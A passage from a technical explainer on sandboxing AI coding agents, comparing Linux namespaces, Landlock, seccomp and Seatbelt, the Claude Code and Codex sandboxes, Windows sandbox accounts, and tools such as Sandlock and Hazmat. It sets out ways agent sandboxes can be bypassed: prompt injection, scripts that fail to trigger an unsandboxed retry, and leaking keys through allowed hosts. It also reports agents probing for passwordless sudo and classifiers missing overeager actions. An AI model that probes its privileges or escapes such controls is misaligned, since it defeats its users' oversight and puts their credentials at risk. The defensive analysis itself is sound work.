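`alice:100000:65536`

This gives her 65,536 IDs starting at 100000. She cannot map them herself, because mapping any ID but her own requires CAP_SETUID outside the namespace. A helper program called newuidmap, which has this privilege, checks the file and writes the mapping for her:

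```
0 1000 1
1 100000 65536
```

In the namespace, ID 0 still maps to Alice on the host, ID 1 maps to 100000, and ID 1001 maps to 101000. A launcher that appears as root in the namespace can now call setresuid(1001, 1001, 1001) and start the test script. On the host, the script runs as user 101000, so the kernel blocks it from opening Alice's private files even if the sandbox exposes them by mistake.

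This solves several problems with the tester account. Alice can use a different ID for each project without going back to the administrator. Her harness can stop the tests, because the kernel gives the owner of a namespace full capabilities over it. If the script creates files that she cannot edit, she can change their owner from inside the namespace. She still has to give user 101000 access to the project, and the helper is another privileged program in which a bug could endanger the whole machine. The helper also has to run before anything sets no_new_privs.

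Kim and Zeldovich, in *Making Linux Protection Mechanisms Egalitarian with UserFS*, had earlier proposed a more direct solution, which was to change Linux so that any user could allocate new user IDs and manage them like files. Linux did not adopt it, but delegated ranges serve much the same purpose, and Docker relies on them when it runs without root.

### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

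The main objection to user namespaces is that they expose more of the kernel to attack. Before 2013, only root could use much of the code that configures networks, firewalls and file systems. Now an ordinary process can gain capabilities by creating a user namespace, then create a network namespace and use those capabilities there to exploit a flaw in that code. All the namespaces share one kernel, so a successful attack can give real root access to the machine. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, lists kernel flaws from 2022 to 2026 that attackers could exploit this way.

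Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a Google report in which 44% of kernel exploits required unprivileged user namespaces. Researchers submitted those exploits for rewards, so the figure does not measure the share of attacks on ordinary machines that require them.

Turning the feature off also creates a security problem, because other sandboxes depend on it. CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, warns that doing so breaks Flatpak applications, rootless containers, and the sandboxes in Chromium and Firefox. Linux distributions have responded in different ways.

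Debian and others added a switch that disables unprivileged user namespaces for the whole machine, but since 2021 Debian has left the namespaces enabled by default. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 also enables them by default, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), a bulletin about a kernel flaw. Until administrators install the corrected kernel, Red Hat suggests disabling the namespaces on machines that do not need them.

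Since versions 23.10 and 24.04, Ubuntu has restricted which programs can make full use of user namespaces. A program needs a suitable profile in AppArmor, a Linux security system that applies a profile to each program. On some Ubuntu machines, an administrator therefore has to add a profile before the sandboxing tool bubblewrap will work.

The security company Qualys found three ways around this restriction. In one, a process runs a permitted program, such as the busybox shell, that can itself run any command. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* argues that these are not vulnerabilities, since they only give a process what most distributions already allow, and that imperfect protection is better than none. That is a fair defence of the restriction as an extra layer, but the restriction cannot be relied on to contain a hostile script that can run programs of its choice.

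In March 2026, Qualys disclosed nine more serious flaws in AppArmor itself, collectively called CrackArmor, which dated from 2017. The Hacker News' *Nine CrackArmor Flaws in Linux AppArmor Enable Root Escalation, Bypass Container Isolation* (2026) describes them as confused deputy flaws. An ordinary user could trick a privileged program into changing AppArmor's profiles, then create user namespaces with full capabilities and, in some cases, become root.

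Blocking user namespaces does not stop every kernel attack either. Salaün's list includes Dirty Frag, a set of flaws disclosed in May 2026, but one of its two attack methods needs no user namespace, according to the security company Mondoo. That method worked on Ubuntu, where AppArmor could block the other.

For Alice's test script, the launcher can let bubblewrap create the namespaces it needs for the sandbox and then forbid any more, since the script itself usually doesn't need to create them. bubblewrap has an option for this. Seccomp can do it too, but somewhat crudely, because a filter cannot read the options for clone3, one of the calls that create namespaces. Those options are in memory that the filter cannot access, so container software has to block the whole call. Landlock's version 12, which the kernel's documentation covered by October 2026, can forbid particular kinds of namespace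 for one process and its descendants.

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp instead of user namespaces. In its developers' comparison, it took about 6 milliseconds to start a command, compared with 30 for bubblewrap and 300 for Docker without root. Like the other tools here, it depends on the kernel having no flaw the script can exploit.

### The mechanisms compared

In the table, "unchanged" means that the process keeps the user ID it had on the host.

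| Mechanism | Who may apply it | What it restricts | Do descendants inherit it? | Can the process undo it? | Identity on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping Linux capabilities | A process that has them | Root's special powers | Yes, but exec may restore them unless the bounding set also excludes them | Only through exec | Unchanged |
| no_new_privs | Any process | Gaining privilege through exec | Yes | No | Unchanged, even when running set-user-ID programs |
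| Seccomp | Any process with no_new_privs, or a privileged one | System calls, by number and simple arguments | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Landlock | Any process with no_new_privs, or a privileged one | Files by directory, network ports and, in newer versions, signals, sockets, capabilities and namespaces | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Seatbelt | Any macOS user | Files, network and system services | Yes | No | Unchanged |
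| Capsicum | Any FreeBSD process | Everything except what its descriptors allow | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| User namespace with one ID | Any user, where the distribution allows it | The IDs and capabilities the process can use | Yes | Not without privilege outside | Unchanged, whatever the ID inside |
| User namespace with a delegated range | A user with a reserved range, through a privileged helper | The same, plus access to the user's private files if the process switches ID | Yes | Not without privilege outside | A separate ID, such as 101000 |
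| Mount, network and process ID namespaces | A process with capabilities in its user namespace | The files, connections and processes it can reach | Yes | Not after it gives up those capabilities | Unchanged |

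## Agents that run commands as their user, and the first sandboxes, 2023 to 2026

At first, coding agents ran every command with the user's ID and all the user's authority, as in Alice's first test run. The main protection was an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could read files freely at launch, but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. A few harmless commands, such as `echo`, needed no approval. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read shell commands and already run `npm install` on strangers' packages several times a week.

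### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the prompts. The company writes that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic does not report how many approved commands users should have refused. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way depends on noticing a mistake in time, and a command that uploads a key can finish in less than a second.

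Anthropic responded first with a sandbox and later with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than it should. Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

### Claude Code's sandbox of October 2025

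Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The harness stays outside and puts limits on each command as it starts. If Alice turns the sandbox on and her agent runs `npm test` on Linux, the following happens:

1. The harness starts the command through bubblewrap. On a Mac, it uses a Seatbelt profile instead.
2. The command can write to the project and a temporary directory, but not to the rest of the disk.
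3. The command gets a network namespace with no connection to Alice's network. Its only way out is a relay to a proxy, which the harness runs outside the sandbox. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks all connections except those to the proxy.
4. The harness sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which direct npm, curl and similar tools to the proxy.
5. The proxy compares the name of each requested host with a list of allowed hosts. The list starts empty, so the harness asks Alice the first time the tests need a package registry.
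6. npm starts the test script, which inherits all these limits and passes them on to anything it starts.

A program that ignores the environment variables in step 4 has no connection. Anthropic notes that plain `ssh` and most database drivers fail for this reason, even when the host is on the list.

Sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, the only setting the figure covers. A large drop was to be expected, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits usually run without a prompt. Anthropic writes that the sandbox reduced prompts "safely", but its announcement gives no measurement of safety, such as a count of attacks or accidents.

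The current version also prevents commands from changing Git hooks, shell startup files, editor settings or Claude Code's own settings inside the project, because other programs may later run or load those files outside the sandbox. This stops a hostile test script from planting a Git hook, though not from changing a build script.

### Codex on macOS and Linux

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. Commands can write to the workspace (the project directory and temporary directories) but have no network access. If a command needs more access, Codex asks the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on macOS, Codex runs each command through `sandbox-exec` with a Seatbelt profile that matches the selected mode.

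OpenAI has changed how it sandboxes Codex on Linux. *Platform sandboxing details* (OpenAI, August 2025) lists Landlock and seccomp. In November, Willison (2025) found the same combination in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, with Landlock restricting files and seccomp blocking the network. OpenAI then added bubblewrap as an option, enabled by a temporary setting. It made bubblewrap the default on 11 March 2026, according to the change log for *codex-linux-sandbox* (OpenAI, 2026).

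Codex on Linux now uses bubblewrap with seccomp, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a fallback for machines where the newer method does not work. The seccomp filter still blocks network calls, and Codex still sets no_new_privs.

Exceptions are easier to make with bubblewrap than with Landlock. A Landlock rule grants access to a directory and everything below it, so a rule that makes the project writable also makes its `.git` directory writable. bubblewrap can mount the project as writable and then mount `.git` over it as read-only. Codex protects `.git` this way, along with two directories that hold agent settings. A commit writes to `.git`, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to make one. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration in `.git`, so its agent can commit inside the sandbox.

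The change also made Codex depend on user namespaces, so on Ubuntu 24.04 it may need the extra AppArmor profile for bubblewrap, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Codex looks for an installed copy of bubblewrap but ignores any in the current working directory, presumably so that a hostile project cannot supply a fake one.

### Why commands can read almost everything

By default, both sandboxes let commands read nearly the whole disk. Wiesen describes this default in Codex as a balance between effectiveness and safety. Writing is easier to restrict than reading because a test run normally writes to few places but reads files from all over the machine, and it can fail if one is missing. OpenAI's example of a strict profile still leaves a "minimal" set of system directories readable, because an agent needs common tools, such as those in `/usr/bin`.

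Alice's test script can therefore still read her SSH keys, her cloud credentials and her other projects. Anthropic's announcement said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys, but under the default settings this depends on the network limit, which leaves several routes open:

- The script can print a key, which then goes to the model provider's servers as part of the prompt. Injected instructions could lead the model to pass the key to a tool outside the sandbox.
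- It can copy a key into a project file that Alice later commits and uploads.
- It can send a key to an allowed host that accepts uploads. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a host that is too broad to be safe. The proxy normally checks only the host's name and does not decrypt the traffic.
- If Alice switches on network access in Codex's default mode, the script can connect to any address. Codex has a proxy that limits destinations, but the user has to enable it separately.

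Users can close off reading themselves. OpenAI's permission profiles, which are still in beta, allow a configuration like this:

```
default_permissions = "tests"

[permissions.tests]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.tests.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

A Codex profile can deny access to the whole disk and then reopen the workspace and the minimal set of tools. It can also deny `.env` files inside the project by pattern. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts. The user may have to limit the depth of this search, and files below that limit could stay readable.

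Claude Code has a setting that blocks reading outside the working directories, and others that block access to particular files and environment variables. It has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the test script still inherits `GITHUB_TOKEN` unless Alice lists it. She can also have Claude Code "mask" the token, so that the script receives a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts she has chosen. The proxy then acts as a credential broker, a process outside the sandbox that holds a secret and uses it only for approved requests. It must decrypt the traffic to do this, a feature that Anthropic labels experimental.

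### Alice's user ID with fewer permissions

On macOS and Linux, both sandboxes run the test script as user 1000 rather than under a separate identity, but they block the script from some of what that user may do. The table shows how the user's permissions and the sandbox's restrictions combine under the default settings.

| What the script tries to do | Ordinary permission check | Sandbox | Result |
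|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test report in the project | Passes, because Alice owns the directory | Permits it | Allowed |
| Add a line to `~/.zshrc` | Passes, because Alice owns the file | Blocks it | Denied |
| Read Alice's SSH key | Passes, because Alice owns the file | Permits it | Allowed |
| Read Bob's private files | Fails | Cannot grant access | Denied |

In the third row, the script gets the key because no rule forbids it. Starting with Alice's authority and subtracting from it goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, at least for reading.

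The script also has Alice's user ID when it communicates with other programs on the laptop. On Linux, Claude Code blocks connections to local sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, the script could use Alice's keys through ssh-agent, because its request would come from her user ID.

### What runs outside the sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands, but a session also includes other processes. Many users add MCP servers, programs that give the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. They can also define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events, such as when the user submits a prompt. The table shows how these processes are treated once a user has turned the sandbox on, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026.

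| Part of the session | In the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their descendants | Yes | bubblewrap or Seatbelt |
| Built-in tools that read files, edit files and fetch web pages | No | Permission rules in the harness |
| Local MCP servers | No | Only the user's own permissions |
| Hooks | No | Only the user's own permissions |
| Commands on the user's exclusion list | No | Approval rules, then only the user's own permissions |

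The second row means users have to write some rules twice. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for people who run agents on unpublished security reports, explains that a sandbox rule against reading `~/.aws` stops a shell command but not Claude Code's own Read tool. Magpie's configuration therefore has a sandbox rule for shell commands and a permission rule for the Read tool. Permission rules are much weaker against shell commands. For example, a rule against `curl` does not match `bash -c 'curl ...'`.

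Codex's sandbox limits apply to its built-in file operations as well as the commands it runs, but MCP servers and connections to other apps have separate controls. Users can write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's rules for its own engineers permit commands such as `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If bubblewrap is missing, it runs commands without a sandbox by default, but an administrator can make it exit instead. On macOS, Codex does not run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy.

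When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may also request to run it again outside, since some tools do not work inside. Normally the harness prompts Alice for approval first. But if she has already set a rule that allows `npm test`, the rule also applies to the second attempt, and the test script runs with her full authority without a prompt. An attacker could write a script that fails deliberately and prints a message that recommends retrying outside the sandbox. Alice can disable these retries with a setting.

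The harness has Alice's full authority and decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in *Choose a sandbox environment*, which says that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for agents that run unattended.

One remedy is to put the harness inside the sandbox as well. Anthropic has published the software behind the sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime. If Alice starts her agent with `srt claude`, the same kind of limits apply to the harness, its file tools, its hooks and its local MCP servers. She has to give them all the access the harness needs, including access to the model provider's servers and Claude Code's settings directory. A process that can write to that directory could add a hook that runs without a sandbox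 the next time she starts Claude Code normally, so Anthropic advises blocking the relevant files. The runtime protects Git hooks automatically, but on Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it does not cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads during the session.

### Sandlock

Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, has the opposite default for reading, so a command can open only the directories its policy names. Sandlock needs no root access and can make some decisions while the command is running.

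It divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox:

1. Sandlock forks. The child applies Landlock rules for files and other limits that do not depend on what the command does later.
2. The child installs a seccomp filter. The filter blocks some system calls, lets most proceed and refers a few to the supervisor.
3. The child waits until the supervisor is ready and then calls exec to start the command.
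4. If the command tries to connect to a host, and the policy limits which hosts it may use, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
5. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the policy and makes the connection for the command. The command cannot change the address after the check, because the kernel never goes back to the original.

The supervisor can also tighten the policy partway through. `npm install` needs the network, for instance, but the tests that follow may not. A program that uses Sandlock can detect when the test runner starts and cut off the network then. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, since hostile code can rename itself, and that the actual limits have to come from Landlock, seccomp and the network policy.

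Another feature splits a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access and pass a result to a second stage that has network access but cannot open the data. This limits what an attacker can do after taking over a stage. The feature does not check what passes between stages, so the first stage could still put a secret in its result.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks covering files, network connections, separate stages, and limits on memory and process count. All ten gave the result the policy required. For example, a command could use the files and hosts on its list, but could not read outside its permitted directories or connect to an unlisted host. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but none of them involved a skilled attacker trying to escape.

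The measured costs were small on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory:

| Test | Without a sandbox | With Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis database, read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Median round trip for a short network message that the supervisor handles | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds |

The extra 35 microseconds per round trip would be hard to notice next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, make, Node.js and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, although Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of tools.

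Sandlock's limits on memory and processes are weaker than the kernel's own, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. A command in Sandlock also keeps Alice's user ID. Sandlock's stricter default for reading makes this less dangerous, because the command cannot read a directory that she forgets to list.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

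NVIDIA's security guidance from January 2026 separates the controls its red team considers mandatory from those it recommends. The red team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and the list draws on its experience and includes no measurements. The table compares most of the controls with Claude Code's shell sandbox, when turned on, and Codex's default sandbox on macOS and Linux.

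| Control | Status | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections to unapproved destinations | Required | Yes, for shell commands | Yes, the network is off |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required | Yes, for shell commands | Yes |
| Block changes to configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Yes for many files, in shell commands | Partly, through three protected directories in the workspace |
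| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Optional | Optional |
| Sandbox hooks, tool servers and everything else the agent starts | Recommended | Only with the sandbox runtime | Not MCP servers |
| Run these processes as their own user, where possible | Recommended | No | No |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | No | No |
| Ask for approval every time an action breaks the limits | Recommended | No, approval can cover a session or longer | Not for commands that a rule allows |

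NVIDIA's three mandatory controls focus on stopping an attacker from sending data out or gaining lasting access. NVIDIA says the agent should be unable to change configuration files even with the user's approval, and the user should make any change by hand. It accepts approval as an occasional fallback for other actions outside the limits. It also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and clearing old sandboxes so that code and credentials do not accumulate in them.

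Blocking reads is only a recommendation, perhaps because a stolen key is of little use to an attacker who cannot send it off the machine. But the allowed hosts and unsandboxed tools described above are gaps in the network limit, and an attacker could use them to send the key out.

A separate user, like the tester account, would still protect Alice's keys if a sandbox rule were missing. NVIDIA's qualification "where possible" reflects a practical obstacle, since Alice's harness cannot switch a child process to another account by itself. Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and Sandlock avoid that obstacle by leaving the user ID unchanged, which is largely why developers could add them to agents without asking every user for an administrator's password.

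## Separate accounts and separate machines for agent commands, 2026

Codex runs an agent's commands under separate user accounts on Windows, but not on macOS or Linux. Wiesen, who joined the Codex team in September 2025, writes that Windows users at the time had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without limits, because Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. OpenAI had hoped to avoid separate accounts and first tried to restrict commands under the user's own account, but could not reliably block the network that way. By the time OpenAI released its Windows app in March 2026, the sandbox used dedicated accounts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*.

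### Identifiers, access lists and tokens

Windows decides who may use a file with the help of three things:

- A security identifier (SID) does the job of a Unix user ID. Users and groups have SIDs, and so does each login session.
- An access-control list (ACL) on a file or directory records which SIDs may read, write or execute it. Unlike Unix permission bits, it can name many users and groups, and it can deny access as well as grant it.
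- A token is an object attached to a process that holds its user's SID, its groups and its privileges. A new process normally gets a copy of its parent's token.

If Alice runs her tests on a Windows laptop, the test script's token contains her SID. The ACL on her SSH key grants that SID read access, so the script can read the key, just as on Linux.

Two other features of Windows were useful to OpenAI. A program can make up a SID that belongs to no user and add it to ACLs. An ordinary process can make a restricted copy of its own token and start a child process with it.

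### Three Windows tools that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer, the built-in Windows sandbox, gives an app only the permissions its developer requested in advance. This suits an app with a fixed purpose, but Codex starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task needs.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Alice's project and tools would be outside it, so Codex would have to recreate her environment and pass files back and forth. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

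Integrity levels are labels such as low, medium and high that Windows puts on processes and files. A process cannot write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the ACL permits it. Codex could have labelled the project low and run commands at that level without administrator rights. But every other low-integrity process on the laptop could then have written to Alice's source code, including programs that Windows runs at that level because they are untrusted.

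### The first design

OpenAI's first design used a made-up SID called `sandbox-write`. During setup, Codex gave this SID permission to write and delete files in the project directory and any other directories the user had chosen. It denied the SID write access to the project's `.git` and two directories of agent settings.

Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. The token still belonged to Alice, but it carried an extra list of three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and a general group called Everyone. When a process with such a token tries to write, Windows makes two checks:

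- The account check: the ACL must allow Alice to write.
- The sandbox check: the ACL must also allow at least one SID on the extra list to write.

Reading requires only the account check.

| What the test script tries to do | Account check | Sandbox check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report in the project | Passes | Passes, through `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| Add a Git hook | Passes | Fails, because the ACL denies `sandbox-write` | Denied |
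| Change Alice's PowerShell startup file | Passes | Fails, because the ACL names none of the three SIDs | Denied |
| Write to a folder that is open to Everyone | Passes | Passes, through Everyone | Allowed |
| Read Alice's SSH key | Passes | Does not apply | Allowed |

The weakness in the fourth row remains in the current version. According to OpenAI's user guide *Windows*, Codex warns about folders that the Everyone group can write to, because the sandbox cannot fully protect them.

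The Windows design worked without administrator rights, but whenever the rules change, Codex has to edit the ACLs on the user's files, which can take a long time in a large project. On macOS, it can generate a new Seatbelt profile instead.

Blocking the network was harder, because adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. Codex instead changed each command's environment so common tools would fail. It set `HTTPS_PROXY` to a local port where nothing was listening, gave Git an SSH command that exited immediately, and placed dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones in the search path.

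Codex on Windows had no network namespace like the one in Claude Code's Linux sandbox, so a program could ignore these settings and open a connection itself. Wiesen calls the settings "advisory" and notes that many harmless programs would have bypassed them too. A hostile test script could have read Alice's SSH key and sent it anywhere.

### Why the firewall needed a separate account

Codex needed to block network access for just one command and the processes it started. Even with administrator rights, it could not have done this with a Windows Firewall rule while the commands ran as Alice.

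| Possible rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Block Alice's account | Her browser and other programs would lose the network too |
| Block `codex.exe` | The rule would not cover Git, Python or other programs that Codex starts |
| Block `python.exe` | Alice could not use Python on the network herself |
| Block port 443 | Her other programs need the port, and the script could use a different one |
| Block tokens that list `sandbox-write` | Windows Firewall cannot match the extra list on a token |

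The `sandbox-write` SID already distinguished the agent's commands from Alice's other programs, but only for file access. The firewall could match the account that owned the token, so OpenAI had to run the commands under a separate account. This reason for using separate accounts is specific to Windows, since a Linux network namespace can cut off a group of processes from the network while they keep Alice's user ID.

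### Two accounts and a runner

The current design has two local accounts. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from CodexSandboxOffline, and no such rule applies to CodexSandboxOnline. A separate setup program asks for administrator approval, so that Codex itself can keep running as an ordinary program. The setup program does the following:

1. It creates the two accounts and the `sandbox-write` SID, if they do not already exist.
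2. It encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts cannot read them. Otherwise, a test script in the offline account might be able to log in to the online one.
3. It creates the firewall rule, or checks the existing one.
4. It gives the sandbox accounts permission to read directories that their commands are likely to need.

Codex still runs as Alice. Its developers planned to have it log in to a sandbox account, restrict the resulting token and use it to start the command. Windows blocked the last step because an ordinary process can start a child with a restricted copy of its own token, but not with another account's token.

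They therefore added a small program called the runner, which works like this:

1. Codex uses the stored password to start the runner under a sandbox account.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token. The extra list again contains Everyone, the login session and `sandbox-write`.
3. The runner starts `npm test` with the restricted token, and the test script inherits it.

The two write checks still apply, but the account check is now for the sandbox account instead of Alice's.

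### The read access that came back

A new Windows account cannot read another user's profile directory. This would have protected Alice's SSH keys, but it would also have hidden settings and tools that her tests might need. OpenAI wanted commands to be able to read whatever the user could, so step 4 of the setup gives the sandbox accounts read access to `C:\Users\alice`, Windows and the installed programs. Because changing so many ACLs can be slow, this step runs in the background. If a command still cannot read a directory, Alice can grant access to it for the current session.

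As a result, a separate account does not by itself keep Alice's files private. The test script can read her SSH key unless the key has its own stricter ACL or she changes Codex's permissions. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, still describes broad read access as the default and says files containing API keys may remain readable.

The main benefit of the accounts in Codex is that the firewall can block their connections. They also make a mistake in the write rules less serious, because a sandbox account normally has no permission to change Alice's startup files.

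### Passwords and the Unix rule

Windows and Unix both stop an ordinary process from taking on another user's identity at will. On Unix, Alice's harness needs a privileged program to start a command as tester. On Windows, Codex can start a process under any account that is allowed to log in and whose password it has.

The Unix command `su` also accepts another user's password, but it is a set-user-ID program owned by root. Windows instead uses a system service that is already running with its own authority, which is closer to the Plan 9 arrangement that Torek preferred to set-user-ID programs. In both systems, an administrator still has to create the account but does not need to approve each command.

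Codex's setup fails if the user declines the administrator prompt, or if a company's policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes. On some laptops the setup succeeds but Windows blocks the accounts from logging in, with error 1385. OpenAI keeps the first design, which has weaker network limits, as a fallback for these cases. A company that locks down its laptops may therefore end up with the weaker sandbox unless its IT department allows the setup.

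Another option is to run Codex in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, so that Codex uses its Linux sandbox. WSL2 normally lets Linux programs start Windows programs by sending a request to the Windows host over a local socket. If a sandbox left this socket open, the test script could easily escape by starting a Windows program. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the socket, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

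Mynavi News' *Google「Antigravity CLI」、Windowsのサンドボックスを管理者権限なしで利用可能に* (2026) reports that the Windows sandbox in Google's command-line agent, Antigravity CLI, has worked without administrator rights and supported Python, Git and npm by default since version 1.2.17, released on 5 October. The report does not explain how Google limits network access.

### Agent accounts built into Windows

Microsoft has also adopted separate accounts. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced that agents acting for a user would get their own standard account and a separate desktop. The feature is off by default. The account lets Windows grant permissions to the agent without changing the user's. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* describes one account for each agent, so two agents on Alice's laptop would have different identities.

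In October 2026 Microsoft released a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer lists the resources that an agent needs, and the system enforces the list with a chosen type of isolation. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes the main types on Windows:

- A process container uses mechanisms based on AppContainer and suits short commands.
- A session container runs the agent under a separate Windows account in its own session, for long tasks or tasks that need a graphical interface.
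- A WSL container provides Linux tools.
- A MicroVM, which is still experimental, uses hardware virtualization for riskier work.

Wiesen's account of what Windows lacked may be out of date, because his post predates this release. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* had already covered the post in June.

### Running an agent as another Unix user

Several small projects set up separate Unix accounts for agents, like Alice's "tester" account. One of them, agent-as-unix-user, runs on Linux. *A⁴U²*, its page in the Python package directory PyPI, says that setup requires root once. Setup creates an account called "agent", a group called "su-as-agent" that includes Alice, and a small launcher.

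The launcher belongs to root and has the set-user-ID bit, and apart from root only members of the group can run it. If Alice types `au run -- npm test`, the following happens:

1. The tool compares a hash of the launcher with a stored value, to make sure that nobody has changed the file.
2. The launcher starts with root's authority. It clears the environment except for two harmless variables and any that Alice has chosen to pass on.
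3. It drops Alice's supplementary groups and switches its group ID and user ID to the agent's.
4. It runs npm.

A launcher owned by tester could not have dropped Alice's groups. Dropping them requires a launcher that starts as root, which adds another such program to the laptop, although it is short and has a single job.

The hash check matters because the launcher is in the agent's home directory. The agent owns that directory, so it could delete the launcher and put another program in its place. Without the check, Alice would run the replacement with her own authority the next time she used the tool.

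The blog post *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* describes running Claude Code and other agents under a separate account with mostly read-only access. It reports that an agent has often checked whether it could use sudo without a password. An account like this should therefore have no sudo rights.

### Sharing the project

Alice could not edit the files that tests created under the tester account. agent-as-unix-user solves this problem in the agent's home directory with two settings that can also work in a project directory. The set-group-ID bit on a directory makes new files belong to the directory's group. A default ACL, which Linux supports in addition to permission bits, then gives that group permission to read and write them. Some problems remain; for example, a file that Alice moves into the directory from elsewhere keeps its old permissions.

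The agent also needs to reach the project. If the project is in `/home/alice`, the agent's account must have search permission on Alice's home directory. The account still cannot list the directory or open her SSH key, but it may be able to open files with loose permissions, such as an `.env` file that everyone can read. Keeping shared projects outside her home directory avoids this.

Alice also has to install the programs in her home directory again for the agent. The project's page points out that this inconvenience is also a safeguard. If both accounts shared a program and the agent could change it, Alice would run the altered version under her own account.

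### Firewall rules for one user

A separate Unix account has full network access by default, but Linux can match outgoing traffic by user ID. If an administrator runs a filtering proxy on port 3128, two rules are enough to limit the agent to it:

```
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent -o lo \
  -p tcp --dport 3128 -j ACCEPT
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent -j REJECT
```

The first rule allows connections to the proxy, and the second rejects everything else, including connections to local databases. These rules cover only IPv4, so IPv6 needs separate rules.

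The example on the project's page also redirects ordinary web traffic to the proxy, which helps with programs that ignore proxy settings. But its last rule would drop the redirected traffic too, because Linux redirects outgoing packets before it filters them. A rule allowing connections to the proxy's port has to come before that last rule. Without it, the agent loses its connection but doesn't gain any unintended access.

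### Hazmat

Hazmat, an open-source tool from March 2026, combines a separate account with a same-user sandbox's restrictions. It began on macOS and now also runs on Linux. Ecosyste.ms' *Hazmat* (2026), which reproduces the project's description from April, shows what happens on a Mac when Alice types `hazmat claude`:

1. Hazmat saves a snapshot of the project, so that she can undo the agent's changes.
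2. It writes a Seatbelt profile for the session. The profile denies everything except the project and the tools it needs.
3. It uses sudo to switch to an account called "agent".
4. It applies the profile and starts Claude Code with permission prompts turned off.

File permissions still protect Alice's SSH key if the profile leaves it readable by mistake, and the profile should still block access if those permissions are too loose.

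Hazmat runs the whole harness under the agent's account, whereas Codex on Windows runs it under Alice's. Hazmat therefore confines the harness's file tools and hooks as well as its shell commands. But the test script has the same user ID and Seatbelt profile as the harness, so it can read whatever the harness can, including the login details that Claude Code stores in the agent's home directory.

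Firewall rules for the agent's account block email, file transfer, Tor and several other protocols. They do not block HTTPS, so a test script can still send the project's source code to almost any website. A domain blocklist blocks some well-known services for receiving stolen data, but an attacker can use a new domain. The agent can also read other programs' files in the shared `/tmp` directory.

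Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration that users can run themselves. A confined command successfully writes a file in a test project, then tries and fails to read a private key in the user's real home directory. This confirms that the basic boundary is in place on that machine but does not test the network rules.

Hazmat's developer describes its design as formally verified with TLA+, a language for writing precise descriptions of how a system should behave. A program called a model checker goes through the states that the description allows and looks for any that break a stated rule. Hazmat's nine specifications have more than 44,000 states in total. They cover:

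- the order of the steps in setup and removal
- the structure of the Seatbelt profile
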